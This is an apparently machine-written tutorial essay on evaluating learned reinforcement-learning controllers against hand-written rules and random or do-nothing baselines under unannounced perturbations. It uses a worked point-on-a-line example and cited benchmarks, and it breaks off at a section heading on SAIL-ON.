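# Testing learned controllers against rule-based and random baselines under unannounced perturbations

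## What the test compares and what it is meant to show

A controller is a procedure that turns observations into actions, step by step. Thermostats and the software that keeps a drone level are both controllers. Reinforcement-learning researchers use the word "policy" for what control engineers call a "controller", and Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) use the two words interchangeably in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*.

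Some controllers follow rules that a person wrote. Others are trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a score, and adjusts the numbers inside a function, usually a neural network, to raise the score. Researchers who train controllers this way want to claim that the controllers generalise, meaning that they keep working when conditions differ from those in training. One way to support this claim is to change something in the environment without warning and compare the learned controller's score with those of a hand-written rule and a policy that acts at random. When the learned controller scores highest, the researchers conclude that it generalises.

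Sometimes that inference is fine. Sometimes it is close to worthless, and the scores alone won't tell a reader which.

### The parts of the test

At each step, the controller receives an observation and picks an action. The environment (engineers say "plant") then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures how well the controller is doing. An episode is a run of steps from a starting state to an end. In *OpenAI Gym* (2016), a software library of reinforcement learning tasks, each episode starts from a randomly drawn state, and the goal is to maximize the expected total reward per episode. A cost is a reward with the sign flipped, so lower is better.

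*Gymnasium* (2024), a later library of the same kind, distinguishes termination, when an episode ends because of something in the environment, such as the robot falling, from truncation, when time runs out. A robot that falls early misses the rewards from all later steps. But if the task adds up penalties instead, falling early stops them from accumulating, so a failed controller can appear to have done well.

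Observations usually omit part of the system's state. A walking robot, for example, may sense its joint angles but not the friction of the floor. An observation-only controller acts on its observations and has no access to the hidden state. It may use past observations as well as the present one, since *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines a policy as a function of the whole trajectory so far. An open-loop controller ignores observations and plays a fixed sequence of actions.

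In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested learned, rule-based and random controllers. Every 15 simulated seconds, each controller decided how many copies of a web service to keep running as traffic rose and fell.

- The learned controllers were neural networks that six RL algorithms trained on one pattern of traffic.
- The rule-based heuristic was one line of arithmetic: multiply the current number of copies by processor load over 70 and round up.
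- The random baseline added or removed up to two copies, with equal probability for each option.

The rule-based controller ran the service at the lowest cost on all six traffic patterns, excluding one algorithm that saved money by running a single copy while the service failed. On bursty traffic, networks trained with PPO broke the service limits 13.7 times on average, against 30.0 for the rule and 33.4 for the random baseline, but cost 24% more than the rule. Which controller did best therefore depends on whether one compares cost or violations.

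The nominal condition is the unperturbed environment used in training. A perturbation family is a set of changes of one kind, such as sensor noise or added mass, indexed by severity. A perturbation is unannounced if the controller gets no signal of it beyond its ordinary observations. A training seed is the number that fixes the random draws in a training run, and a test seed does the same for a test episode. Testing one trained network on forty test seeds measures how it performs over forty episodes, but not whether a second training run would have produced a network as good.

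### Three claims that a win might support

The most modest claim is that the learned controller scores higher while the perturbation is on. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) provides an example. Under a grid of disturbances, its learned controller survived 77.29% of the time, averaged over three training seeds, while a model-based comparison controller survived 50.35%. The paper concludes only that the learned system has a wider disturbance envelope than this one model-based controller. The result does not settle which learned design is the most robust, since someone could train a rival for this particular protocol.

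A separate claim is that the learned controller loses less performance than its rivals under perturbation. Testing this means comparing each controller's results with and without the perturbation. In the locomotion study, this claim is equivalent to saying that the learned controller performs better under perturbation, because every controller completed every undisturbed episode. The learned controller's completion rate fell by about 23 percentage points, and the model-based controller's fell by about 50.

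They come apart in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025). The learned controller strayed from its flight path by 2.29 m on average under random disturbances and by 2.77 m under disturbances that an adversary picked to hurt. The baseline controller went from 4.98 m to 5.96 m. The learned controller flew closer to the path both times, no argument there. But did it lose less? Its error grew by 0.48 m against 0.98 m, which sounds like half the damage. In proportion, its error grew by 21% and the baseline's by 20%. The paper reports "enhanced robustness"; whether these numbers support that depends on whether one subtracts or divides. (Neither condition was free of disturbance, either, so the loss from a true nominal condition is unknown.)

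The ambitious claim is that the learned controller has picked up something that no simple rule captures. Many readers take "generalises" to mean this. A single simple rule that matches the network would refute the claim, but no test can include every simple rule. Beating one rule therefore supports the claim only roughly to the extent that somebody competent tried hard to write that rule.

### A running example small enough to do by hand

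Take a point on a line that starts at position 1 and should be at 0. At each step the controller observes the position x and applies a push u:

x(t+1) = x(t) + θ·u(t), with x(0) = 1.

The hidden number θ is +1 in the nominal condition and −1 under the perturbation, which reverses the direction of every push. The controller observes x but not θ. The penalty is the sum of x² over the eleven time steps from t = 0 to t = 10.

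| Controller | Cost, θ = +1 | Cost, θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (u = 0) | 11 | 11 |
| Random steps of +1 or −1 (expected cost) | 66 | 66 |
| Rule u = −x | 1 | 1,398,101 |
| Same rule, sign reversed whenever \|x\| has grown | 1 | 5 |
| Controller that receives θ (oracle reference) | 1 | 1 |

Doing nothing leaves x at 1, so the sum of x² over the eleven time points is 11. With random steps, the expected value of x² after t steps is 1 + t, so the expected sum is 66. The rule u = −x is perfect in the nominal condition, where it moves the point to 0 in one step. With θ = −1, the same rule doubles x at every step, so the sum is 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4¹⁰.

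The fourth controller starts the same way. With θ = −1, its first push moves x from 1 to 2. Because the distance has grown, the rule reverses its sign, and the next push moves x to 0. The total cost is 1 + 4 = 5. The last row is the oracle reference, the score of a controller that gets the hidden perturbation as an input. No observation-only controller can score 1 in both columns, because it makes its first push before it has any evidence about θ.

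Suppose a network trained on this plant has a cost of 2 in the nominal condition and 50 under the perturbation (both numbers are invented). Under the perturbation, it beats the plain rule by a factor of almost 28,000, and it also beats the random baseline. A paper could truthfully report both wins, even though the network's cost under the perturbation is ten times that of the sign-reversing rule and more than four times that of a controller that does nothing.

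The claim about losing less is even weaker here. Doing nothing and acting at random are useless as controllers, but both lose exactly zero when θ flips, so by that measure alone they are the most robust observation-only controllers in the table.

A learned controller can beat the plain rule by an enormous margin and still not match a rule that stores one bit, the current sign, plus the last reading, which it needs to check whether |x| has grown. Tuning the plain rule wouldn't have helped. With u = −kx, each step multiplies x by 1 − k if θ = +1 and by 1 + k if θ = −1, so any k other than zero makes |x| grow under one of the two signs, and k = 0 does nothing. The plain rule has the wrong structure for this perturbation, which mostly explains a huge margin over it.

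Control theorists have studied close relatives of this plant for forty years, which suggests it is not a trick. Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, computed the best control law for a plant that adds up its inputs, as this one does, when the strength of the input is constant but unknown. Bernhardsson (1989), in *Dual control of a first‐order system with two possible gains*, studied a noisy plant whose gain has only two possible values, and found that probing, i.e. acting partly in order to learn, occurs in more situations as the plant becomes more unstable. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, points out that no linear controller with fixed coefficients can even stabilize an unstable plant with an unknown input sign, whereas a controller that estimates the input's effect can do much better.

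Good solutions to this problem look a lot like the fourth row. Rantzer's lecture slides, *Dual Control*, treat a related plant that is noisy and unstable, x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t), with b equal to +1 or −1. For one setting of the trade-off between robustness and performance, the optimal law is u = 0.63x or u = −0.63x. To choose the sign, the law multiplies each past input by the change in x that followed it, after subtracting the plant's own growth from that change, and adds up the products. If a stronger guarantee is required, the law uses about twice the gain, 1.3, while there is little evidence about the sign. An older solution, due to Nussbaum and described in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (2025), uses a gain that alternates between positive and negative with growing amplitude until one direction works. Kjellqvist's *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional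 information state* has a proportional rule whose sign is "learned, forgotten, and relearned online". A test with reversed actuators that includes only fixed-gain rules therefore leaves out the textbook solution.

### How the ambitious claim has fared

Researchers have suspected before that neural networks get credit for easy tasks. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) compared very simple policies, trained on six simulated locomotion tasks, with published neural-network scores. On the two-legged walker, a linear policy, in which each motor command is a weighted sum of the observations, scored 5234, against 5594 for the network. A slightly richer policy, which used a weighted sum of random sine waves of the observations, scored 5867. It beat the networks on five of the six tasks with the random noise in its actions switched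 off, and on three with the noise left on. These simple policies were also learned, so the result shows how simple a learned policy can be and still do well on these tasks. The comparison did not include hand-written rules.

The same policies were also brittle. The walker walked well if it started upright and close to its usual gait, but a small perturbation made it fall, and it could not get up. When Rajeswaran and colleagues trained from a wide range of starting states, including some with the walker flat on the ground, the policies resisted pushes better, even though training had included no pushes.

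Both findings have held up, with complications. In *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026), language models had one hour per attempt to write controllers as ordinary code, without neural networks. On the one-legged hopper, the best controller was a linear policy with searched coefficients, which earned 98% of the RL reference's return. On the walker, another linear policy beat the reference, 5265 to 4701. Both policies then failed all sixteen test episodes under each of four changes, applied one at a time: a heavier torso, a slipperier floor, weaker motors and stronger gravity. Another simple walking controller, of a hand-designed type called SIMBICON, survived all four changes, though it earned only 69% of the reference's return.

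Learned controllers have also beaten written ones. Wei and colleagues trained a network with randomised physics, pushes, noise and delay. Under 100-newton pushes on a simulated humanoid, it succeeded in 95% of episodes, compared with 67.5% for the best written controller. This is decent evidence for the ambitious claim, although showing that no program written in an hour can match the network falls well short of showing that no simple rule can. In fluid control, *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) reports that written heuristics beat the best RL controller on 8 of 13 tasks, tied on 2 and lost on 3. These results suggest that the ambitious claim is sometimes plausible but should not be assumed by default.

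### What a fair test has to get right

Each step below can spoil the comparison by itself, and the small plant shows how.

1. Choose the perturbations without an eye to who will win. Flipping θ to −1 ruins the rule u = −x. Reduce θ to 0.8 instead and the same rule costs about 1.04 and looks superb.
2. Keep the perturbation hidden from every contestant. A network that picks up θ through some side channel is the oracle reference under another name.
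3. Give all contestants the same observations, past ones included. If the network has memory and the rule gets only the present x, nobody can write the fourth row of the table.
4. Build the rule that a competent engineer would enter, and tune it. Zhang and colleagues list untuned rules among the reasons why published comparisons disagree. Fairness cuts both ways here: Wei and colleagues trained extra networks under randomised physics because a network trained only in the nominal condition is an unfair reference for a robustness test.
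5. Run the random baseline, and also the do-nothing and open-loop controllers, which can be much harder to beat.
6. Score enough training seeds and test seeds, and report nominal and perturbed results separately. Averaged over the two signs, u = −x costs 699,051, a number that hides a perfect score.
7. Find out why the winner won. If the network on the small plant does well, take away its memory and run it again.

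## Choosing what to perturb

The choice of perturbation can unintentionally decide which controller performs best, because a perturbation may affect some controllers and not others. A broken sensor doesn't affect a controller that ignores its sensors, and a broken motor doesn't affect one that does nothing. Before choosing, a tester needs to list everything that could change and which controllers each change would affect.

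### The parts that can change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into five mechanisms. Write s for the state, o for the observation, a for the action, s′ for the next state and r for the reward. The probability of everything that happens in the step is then a product:

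p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

A tester can alter each factor separately:

- p(s), at the start of an episode, is the initial state, such as where a robot stands.
- p(o | s) is the observation mechanism: sensor noise, a shifted camera.
- p(a | s, o) covers the implementation of the controller, for example the numerical precision at which a network runs.
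- p(s′ | s, a) is the dynamics.
- p(r | s, a, s′) is the reward.

The dynamics factor covers anything that changes which state follows a given state and action, such as a heavier body, a gust of wind or a motor with crossed wires. Wibowo and colleagues also include motor noise, because *a* stands for the action before the noise. When comparing controllers, it helps to treat the action channel (whatever happens to a command on its way to the plant) and outside forces each as its own family, because different controllers are immune to each.

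Unlike other perturbations, a new reward can change a finished controller's score but not its actions, because the controller does not normally take reward as an input. Changing the reward is therefore a useful test only if the controllers being compared keep learning.

In a gridworld experiment by Wibowo and colleagues, an agent on a 30 × 30 grid looks for a goal among ten obstacles and sees only the cells around it. They trained three RL algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, for 400 episodes and changed one mechanism after episode 250. The change was one of five: the start moved from the bottom side to the right side, the view shifted by one cell along both axes, the obstacles began to move, the rewards took new values, or the network's outputs were coarsely rounded. The table gives the mean adaptation score over five runs. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines success before and after the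 change, success at the end and recovery time.

| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observations | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Implementation | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

Each algorithm ranks first under at least one perturbation. DQN would rank first by a wide margin in a paper that tested only moving obstacles, and PPO would rank first in one that tested only the shifted view.

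The runs vary a lot, and several of the gaps are small compared with that variation. The experiment had no rule-based or random baseline. Because learning continued, the score measures relearning rather than the robustness of a finished controller. The experiment also reports the immediate effect of each change, but that figure is close to useless here because success is a moving average over 50 episodes, so a single episode can lower it by at most 0.02. DQN's immediate drop of 0.020 after the change of starting side is therefore the largest the measure allows, though it looks tiny.

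The ranking of finished controllers also depends on the perturbation. Wibowo and colleagues also reworked results from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark in which networks act from camera images. On its robot-hand tasks, two methods called PIE-G and SGQN had similar success rates in training, 86% and 89% respectively (values they read off published curves). PIE-G succeeded more often under the harder colour changes, 60% to 32%, while SGQN did better under the harder camera changes, 51% to 16%.

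### Who is immune to what

When a comparison includes only learned controllers, a perturbation can lower the score of every controller in it. This is no longer true once random, do-nothing and open-loop controllers are included. The table lists the controllers whose expected score stays the same at every severity because of how they work.

| Family | Example | Unaffected by construction |
|---|---|---|
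| Initial state | The robot starts on its back | Nobody |
| Observations | Noise, an offset, a dead sensor | Random, do-nothing and open-loop controllers; any controller that does not read the altered sensor |
| Implementation | Coarse rounding of a network's outputs | Every contestant that does not run on the altered code |
| Dynamics | Heavier body, slippery floor | Nobody in general |
| Action channel, reversed | A motor with crossed wires | Do-nothing; random, if each draw is independent and equally likely to push either way |
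| Action channel, weakened | A motor at half strength | Do-nothing |
| Action channel, delayed | Commands arrive three steps late | Do-nothing; random with independent draws, apart from the first few steps |
| Outside forces | Pushes, wind | Nobody |
| Reward | A new penalty for effort | Do-nothing, which makes no effort; other finished controllers act as before but score differently |

An open-loop walker swings a robot's legs in a fixed rhythm without reading any sensors, so it keeps exactly the same gait under any amount of sensor noise. Sensor noise can also affect a rule-based controller and a learned network unequally. If the rule reads only a velocity sensor and the network reads both velocity and position, noise on the velocity sensor corrupts the rule's only input but leaves the network a clean position signal.

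The point on a line from the previous section illustrates this. The cost is again the sum of x² over eleven time steps, starting from x = 1. We add an open-loop controller that pushes by −1 once and then stops. Each column shows one perturbation: reversed pushes, independent sensor noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, a start at x = 3, and an outside force that adds 1 to x at every step.

| Controller | Nominal | Reversed | Sensor noise | New start | Outside force |
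|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 11 | 11 | 11 | 99 | 506 |
| Random steps of ±1 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 154 | 561 |
| Push −1 once, then stop | 1 | 41 | 1 | 49 | 386 |
| Rule u = −x | 1 | 1,398,101 | 91 | 9 | 11 |

The costs are expected values. Under sensor noise, the rule pushes by the negative of its reading, so the next x is the negative of the noise. Each of the ten later steps then costs 9 on average, so the total is 1 + 10 × 9 = 91.

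Doing nothing wins under reversal, the single blind push wins under sensor noise, and the rule easily wins the other two. A tester who used only the reversal and noise columns would conclude that feedback is harmful, and one who used only the last two columns would conclude that a one-line rule is enough, even though both had measured accurately.

Baselines that are immune to a perturbation are still useful. If a network still beats the blind push under heavy sensor noise, its sensors are worth reading. But a smaller loss for the network than for the rule may reflect the choice of sensor more than the choice of controller.

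### Changing one thing at a time

If several things change at once, a tester can't tell which one made the controller perform worse. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky et al., 2026) is designed to avoid this problem. Its task is a simple platform game in which a character runs and jumps to the right, and the network sees only the picture on the screen. The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings in six groups. The two settings in each pair differ in exactly one visual property and have the same physics and rewards.

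If a network acts on the current image alone, averaging its actions over all the images a game state could produce gives an ordinary policy on states. A new background can affect the game only by changing that policy, so any drop in score comes from the network acting differently in the same state.

Cherepanov and colleagues trained a standard image network with PPO, using ten training seeds for each pair. Success fell from 83% to 11% on average under image filters such as brightness or hue, from 82% to 16% under lighting effects, and from 90% to 42% under new backgrounds, but only from 76% to 60% when the character itself looked different. These figures are optimistic because they use each run's best value over the whole of training.

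Isolation also exposes differences within a group. A network trained on a black background lost 98.9% of its success when the background became noise, while one trained on three background pictures lost none on a fourth. Calling the first network robust to background changes would be false, but on this evidence the description is reasonably fair for the second.

Using the 34 pairs to compare an image network with a hand-written rule would be unfair to the network for two reasons. A rule that gets the character's position from the simulator would, by construction, lose no performance on any pair. Cherepanov and colleagues also selected the pairs after a pilot run with the same kind of network, so as to cover both mild and severe failures. That is sensible for diagnosing image networks, but it would bias the comparison because the pairs were chosen using the network's known failures.

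*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) isolates changes in hidden dynamics, as Cherepanov and colleagues isolate changes in pictures. The state is a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1, and the controller has 32 steps to turn them all to 0. At every step the controller flips one cell, and then a rule rewrites all the cells at once, each according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. The controller sees the cells and the clock but never the rule. Training uses one set of rules and testing uses 30 others. The observations, the actions and the goal stay the same, so a difference between training and test scores comes from the rules.

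With 20 training seeds per method, all seven learned methods did worse on the new rules. The best, a version of DQN that trains on randomly altered observations, fell from 8.2% success to 5.6%. A world-model method, which learns to predict the next state and plans with its predictions, fell from 6.2% to 3.6%. These success rates are so low, though, that they raise the question of whether any agent could have done better.

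### Could anyone have succeeded?

A failure counts against a controller only if the perturbed task can be solved. If it can't, every controller will fail regardless of its ability.

Pan checked this with a random-shooting planner that has access to the hidden rule. At each step, the planner simulates 512 random sequences of eight flips and carries out the first flip of the best one. This limited search succeeded about 18.7% of the time, even with access to the rule. A success rate of 5.6% is about 30% of that, so it looks less like total failure.

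The planner's score is a reference point, not an upper limit. Pan also ran a controller that starts without knowing the rule and updates a probability for every candidate rule after each step. It reached 20.2% on the new rules, beating the planner, which knew the rule. On a smaller tape, with 16 cells and 16 steps, Pan reports that every rule in the sweep was solvable, yet the planner reached only 48%. On two chaotic rules, the planner solved 10% and 5%, while a network that was trained on each rule alone and infers its situation from recent steps solved 95% and 94%.

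A single success shows that the task can be solved from that starting state, no matter who achieves it or how much inside information they have. A weak planner's failure is therefore not evidence enough to call the task unsolvable.

Sometimes one can find the witness by hand, and it's worth trying. Three of the 256 rules show why:

- Rule 0 turns every cell to 0. Any action wins at the first step, including a random one, so the rule cannot separate contestants.
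- Rule 255 turns every cell to 1. No contestant can ever win, on a tape of any size. Pan's sweep of solvable rules must have left this one out or counted success differently.
- Rule 204 leaves every cell as it is. The controller "flip any cell that reads 1" wins within 32 steps from every start.

Two versions of DQN that trained only on rule 204, on the full 32-cell tape, succeeded in 0% of episodes. This failure does count against them, because a one-line rule solves the task.

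The mix of cases matters as much as their solvability. Pan chose the 30 test rules automatically for diversity, and 22 of them turned out to be chaotic. In a separate check with one episode per rule, the informed planner solved none of those 22. An average over all 30 is therefore mostly an average over cases in which even the reference scores nothing. (The success rates are also safer to use than Pan's distance scores. DQN supposedly finishes within 0.1 of the goal in 13.2% of episodes and at an average distance of 0.927. With that many near misses and successes, the average could not exceed 0.881.)

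### How hard to push

Even a solvable perturbation is uninformative at the wrong strength. For example, under sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the earlier rule u = −x has a cost of 1.1, barely above its nominal cost of 1. At a standard deviation of 1 its cost is 11, the same as doing nothing, and at 3 it does worse than random. Whether the rule appears to cope with sensor noise therefore depends entirely on the noise level the tester chose. A perturbation that is too mild leaves every competent controller close to its best score, while one that is too harsh makes them all score badly, so that a controller that was already failing looks stable because its score barely changes.

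*LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve learned policies on household tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, at three levels of visual disturbance. The Low level changes textures and lighting. Mid also changes the camera and material shading, and High adds distracting objects, lens distortion and a different robot colour. Each disturbed episode starts with the same random placement of robot and objects as a matching undisturbed episode, which is good practice.

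On the simplest tasks, the policy XR-1 scored 90.0%, 85.4% and 70.5% across the three levels, from Low to High. DM0.5 scored 89.3%, 86.9% and 83.0%. A third policy, π0.5, scored only 83.5% at Low but finished ahead of XR-1 at High, with 78.8%. Each figure is based on 1,000 episodes, so XR-1's 0.7-point lead over DM0.5 at Low could easily be chance, but DM0.5's 12.5-point lead at High could not. On longer tasks, XR-1 led by about ten points at Low and trailed by three at High. Diffusion Policy, the weakest of the twelve, scored 10.0%, 10.5% and 9.7% on the simple tasks. Its score barely fell between Low and High because it was already so low.

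However, each level combines several changes, so XR-1's drop at High could come from the lens, the clutter or the robot's new colour, and there is no way to tell which from the scores. Wang and colleagues also trained each policy only once, so the ranking might change with a second training run.

A sweep gives finer information than three presets. DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, runs a robustness leaderboard for the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the joint between the links. The controller must swing the pendulum up from hanging and keep it upright until ten seconds have passed. The first test varies the error in each assumed physical parameter over 21 steps, and four more do the same for noise on the velocity readings, noise on the motor torque, the motor's response, and time delay. A sixth test applies 50 random perturbation profiles. The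 total score is the unweighted average of the percentage of successful swing-ups in each test.

These four controllers score highest of the seven. The first three are networks trained with RL. TVLQR is engineered and follows a precomputed swing-up using feedback gains that vary over time. The last column is recalculated without the delay test.

| Controller | Model errors | Velocity noise | Torque noise | Motor response | Delay | Perturbations | Score | Without delay |
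|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History SAC | 58.1 | 23.8 | 100 | 100 | 90.5 | 78 | 0.751 | 0.720 |
| AR-EAPO | 67.6 | 28.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.2 | 64 | 0.727 | 0.720 |
| evolsac | 64.8 | 23.8 | 100 | 100 | 47.6 | 76 | 0.687 | 0.729 |
| TVLQR | 48.1 | 19.0 | 100 | 95.2 | 23.8 | 78 | 0.607 | 0.681 |

Removing the delay test, one of six, moves evolsac from third to first and shrinks History SAC's lead over the engineered controller from 0.144 to 0.039. Most of the apparent advantage of learned over engineered controllers at the top of this leaderboard therefore comes from handling delay. That advantage is real if the real machine has delays as large as those tested, but otherwise it is mostly an artefact of how the tests are weighted.

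The torque-noise test does not separate these four controllers, since all of them pass all 21 steps. In the velocity-noise test, even the best controller passes only six steps, so all four fail on most of the sweep. The end of the range also implicitly weights the test. If a controller handles delays up to some fixed limit and fails beyond it, doubling the longest delay in the sweep roughly halves both its percentage and its lead over a controller that fails at shorter delays.

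Perturbations from different families can have the same numerical size but differ in severity. Wibowo and colleagues rearranged results from Robust Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark, by mechanism. In those results, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the return of a PPO network on a simulated running robot by 84% when applied to observations and by 34% when applied to actions. This does not prove that the network handles motor trouble better, because joint angles and motor commands have no common scale.

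### Fixing the choice in advance

All of these choices are defensible in several ways, and that is exactly why a tester has to make them before seeing a result.

A good set of perturbations starts with a list of the faults that could plausibly occur where the controller will work. The table of immunities can then be filled in, sensor by sensor, for the controllers being compared. Perturbation families to which a controller is immune should stay in the test but be labeled, and most of the rest should be able to lower the performance of both the learned controller and the main rule. At least one hidden change should alter which action is best, as reversal does, because a network's memory may otherwise be of little use.

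Each perturbation should change one parameter, and combinations should form a separate group with its own score. Each perturbed episode should start from the same state and test seed as an unperturbed one.

Each combination of perturbation family and severity belongs in the main comparison only if some controller has been shown to succeed from the test's starting states, even if it needs access to the hidden change. Cases where no such controller has been found belong in a separate report and should not count against any controller.

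The range of each sweep should come from physical limits where they are known. Where they aren't, it should come from tests on a pilot controller that is not part of the comparison, and run from the level that barely affects that controller to the level at which it nearly always fails. The sweep should include the levels in between, because the ranking of the compared controllers may change there.

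Evaluators should weight the perturbation families by how often each fault is likely to occur. If nobody knows how often the faults occur, evaluators should weight the families equally, publish every family's score next to the total, and recompute the total with each family left out in turn. If the winner changes, they should name the families their claim depends on.

Experimenters should record and date all their choices about what to perturb before the first scored run. The paper can still include perturbation families added later, under a separate heading and excluded from the total.

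## Keeping the perturbation hidden from every contestant

A tester can hide that a perturbation has happened, which one it was, and what family it came from. Calling a perturbation "unannounced" means only that contestants aren't told about it during the run. Information about the family usually leaks much earlier, when someone writes the rules or trains the network.

The effect of hiding one fact about a perturbation depends on what else is hidden. In the earlier example of the point on a line, suppose a hidden change reverses every push. If reversal is the only possible change, telling the controller that something has changed also reveals what the change is, and the controller can score 1 instead of 5. The same message would not identify the change if the pushes might also have become weaker or stronger.

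### How the family gets into a controller

Whoever wrote the sign-reversing rule knew that pushes might reverse. The rule treats any growth in |x| as evidence of a reversal, which is correct as long as nothing else makes |x| grow. Suppose a single shove from outside adds 1 to x at step 5.

| Controller | Cost, shove only | Cost, shove and reversal at step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule u = −x | 2 | 342 |
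| Same rule, sign reversed whenever \|x\| has grown | 6 | 2 |

When only the shove occurs, the second rule misclassifies the shove as a reversal, pushes the wrong way once and incurs three times the plain rule's cost. Such a rule is legitimate, since engineers are supposed to design for the faults they expect. But its score on reversals partly measures how good a hint its author had, so comparing it with a network trained without that hint is unfair.

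Training can put the same hint into a network. The usual way is domain randomization: the simulator draws some of its physical parameters at random for each training episode, so the network practises on many slightly different plants. (An engineer can tune a rule over the same draws.)

Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*, showed how much exposure to perturbations during training can matter. They evolved short control programs by repeated mutation and selection, and trained neural networks for comparison. In one task, the controller balances a pole on a cart while the track tilts, the motor's strength changes or the joint's friction changes, and no sensor reports any of it. Programs and networks trained only on the unchanging version did not cope with these changes, but both methods produced controllers that adapted when training included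 them. The changes were unannounced in every run, so the difference came from the training conditions.

If the test draws its perturbations from the training range, it measures interpolation, which is performance under conditions like those the network trained on. Suppose someone develops the rule u = −x for pushes whose strength θ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Its cost never exceeds 1.34 in that range, but rises to 11 at θ = 2 and about 5,985 at θ = 2.5. A thousand fresh test draws between 0.5 and 1.5 would not reveal this increase.

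Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, faced the same problem with a real machine. One network drives a motorized cart along a track to swing a hanging pendulum upright, and a second network then keeps it balanced. Xu and Tran trained swing-up networks in simulation with different amounts of domain randomization, then tested them first in simulation and then in the lab.

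One setup randomised every physical parameter by up to 10%, widening the range gradually during the first 100 episodes. In simulation, its network got the pendulum near upright in all 100 undisturbed episodes and in 88 of 100 under the most severe disturbance. In the lab, a network from this setup swung the pendulum for 200 seconds without getting it close enough to upright for the handover. The only swing-up network that worked on the machine came from a setup that randomised three motor parameters by up to 5%.

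So a wider training range doesn't guarantee a controller that works outside it. The evidence is thin because Xu and Tran ran what they call a limited campaign, and the setups differed in several ways at once. Each setup also produced only one network, so luck in training may have affected the results. There was no rule-based or random contestant. The balancing network trained without any randomization of the physics, and it recovered on the real machine from taps of up to about 14 degrees.

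Agents can sometimes do better if they haven't trained on the perturbation they will face. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on small-grid versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, with noise added to the probabilities that determine which state follows which. A ghost, for example, could occasionally make a normally impossible move. Some agents trained and played in the noisy game, while others trained in the clean game and met the noise only in the test. In averages over 500 agents per result, the clean-trained agents often scored higher, though they did worse on one PacMan grid.

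The agents that trained on the noisy game hadn't found its best policy, since by definition no agent can beat that policy there. Most of these agents were simple learners that store a value for every state and action, so the effect may not carry over to large networks. Still, the result means that an agent trained on the test perturbation is a poor substitute for the oracle reference, and that a tester can't assume earlier exposure helped the winner. The write-up should disclose the exposure anyway, because it can decide the result, as it did with the tilting track.

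### A ladder of held-out conditions

"Held out" can mean almost anything from a new random number to a new kind of fault. It helps to arrange the possibilities as a ladder:

1. New seeds. The test uses the training families and severities, with fresh random draws. This is interpolation.
2. New severities. The family is familiar, but the test goes beyond the range used in training. A severity that falls between two practised ones still belongs on rung 1.
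3. New combinations. The contestants have met a heavier body and a slippery floor separately, and the test applies both.
4. A new family. No contestant's training has included it, and no contestant's builder has seen it.

The same test can be on different rungs for different contestants. If a network has trained under pushes and the rule's author never considered them, a push test is on rung 1 or 2 for the network and on rung 4 for the rule. The humanoid push test by Wei and colleagues, which a network won, is on rung 2 at best for that network, because its training included pushes. The win still has some value, but it doesn't show that the network can handle kinds of trouble it has never met.

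Results on rung 4 are scarcer. Kelly and colleagues report a preliminary finding that hiding part of the state and adding motor noise during evolution produced programs that adapted to cart-pole changes they had never encountered. This did not work for their networks with memory. Moving a controller trained only in simulation to a real machine also comes close to rung 4, because the machine differs from the simulator in ways that nobody thought to list.

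### When the change arrives

On the small plant, the rule u = −x fails badly if a reversal comes at the start of the episode. If it comes at any later step, the total cost is 1, because x is already 0 and the rule applies no push to reverse. A mid-episode change therefore tests a controller only if the controller still has an error to correct, which is why the shove in the earlier table matters.

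If the plant changes at the start of an episode, everything the controller observes comes from the same plant. Domain randomization normally works this way, and Xu and Tran kept each draw fixed for the whole episode. If the plant changes mid-episode, the controller's earlier observations are out of date, and a controller with memory has to stop relying on them. The mid-episode test is the relevant one for a robot that may break while it is working. However, some controllers fail before the change, so testers should count those failures separately.

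The clearest example is another experiment by Kelly and colleagues, with a simulated four-legged robot. At a random moment in each ten-second episode, all the motors in one randomly selected leg go limp. The controller observes 37 numbers, such as joint angles and velocities, none of which is a fault signal. The best evolved program avoided falling whichever leg failed, although it struggled to keep moving forward when the front-left leg failed. A network without memory coped only when the back-right leg failed, and one with memory could not cope with the failure of any leg.

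The program condenses its observations into four codes. The sequence of codes repeats steadily while the robot walks normally and changes when a leg breaks. Kelly and colleagues conjecture that this change triggers the new gait. Legs had also broken during evolution, so this test is on rung 1 for the program. Finding the program took 20 repeated searches, so the experiment shows that such a program exists but gives little reason to expect that a single search would find one.

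### SAIL-ON, and whether its agents knew

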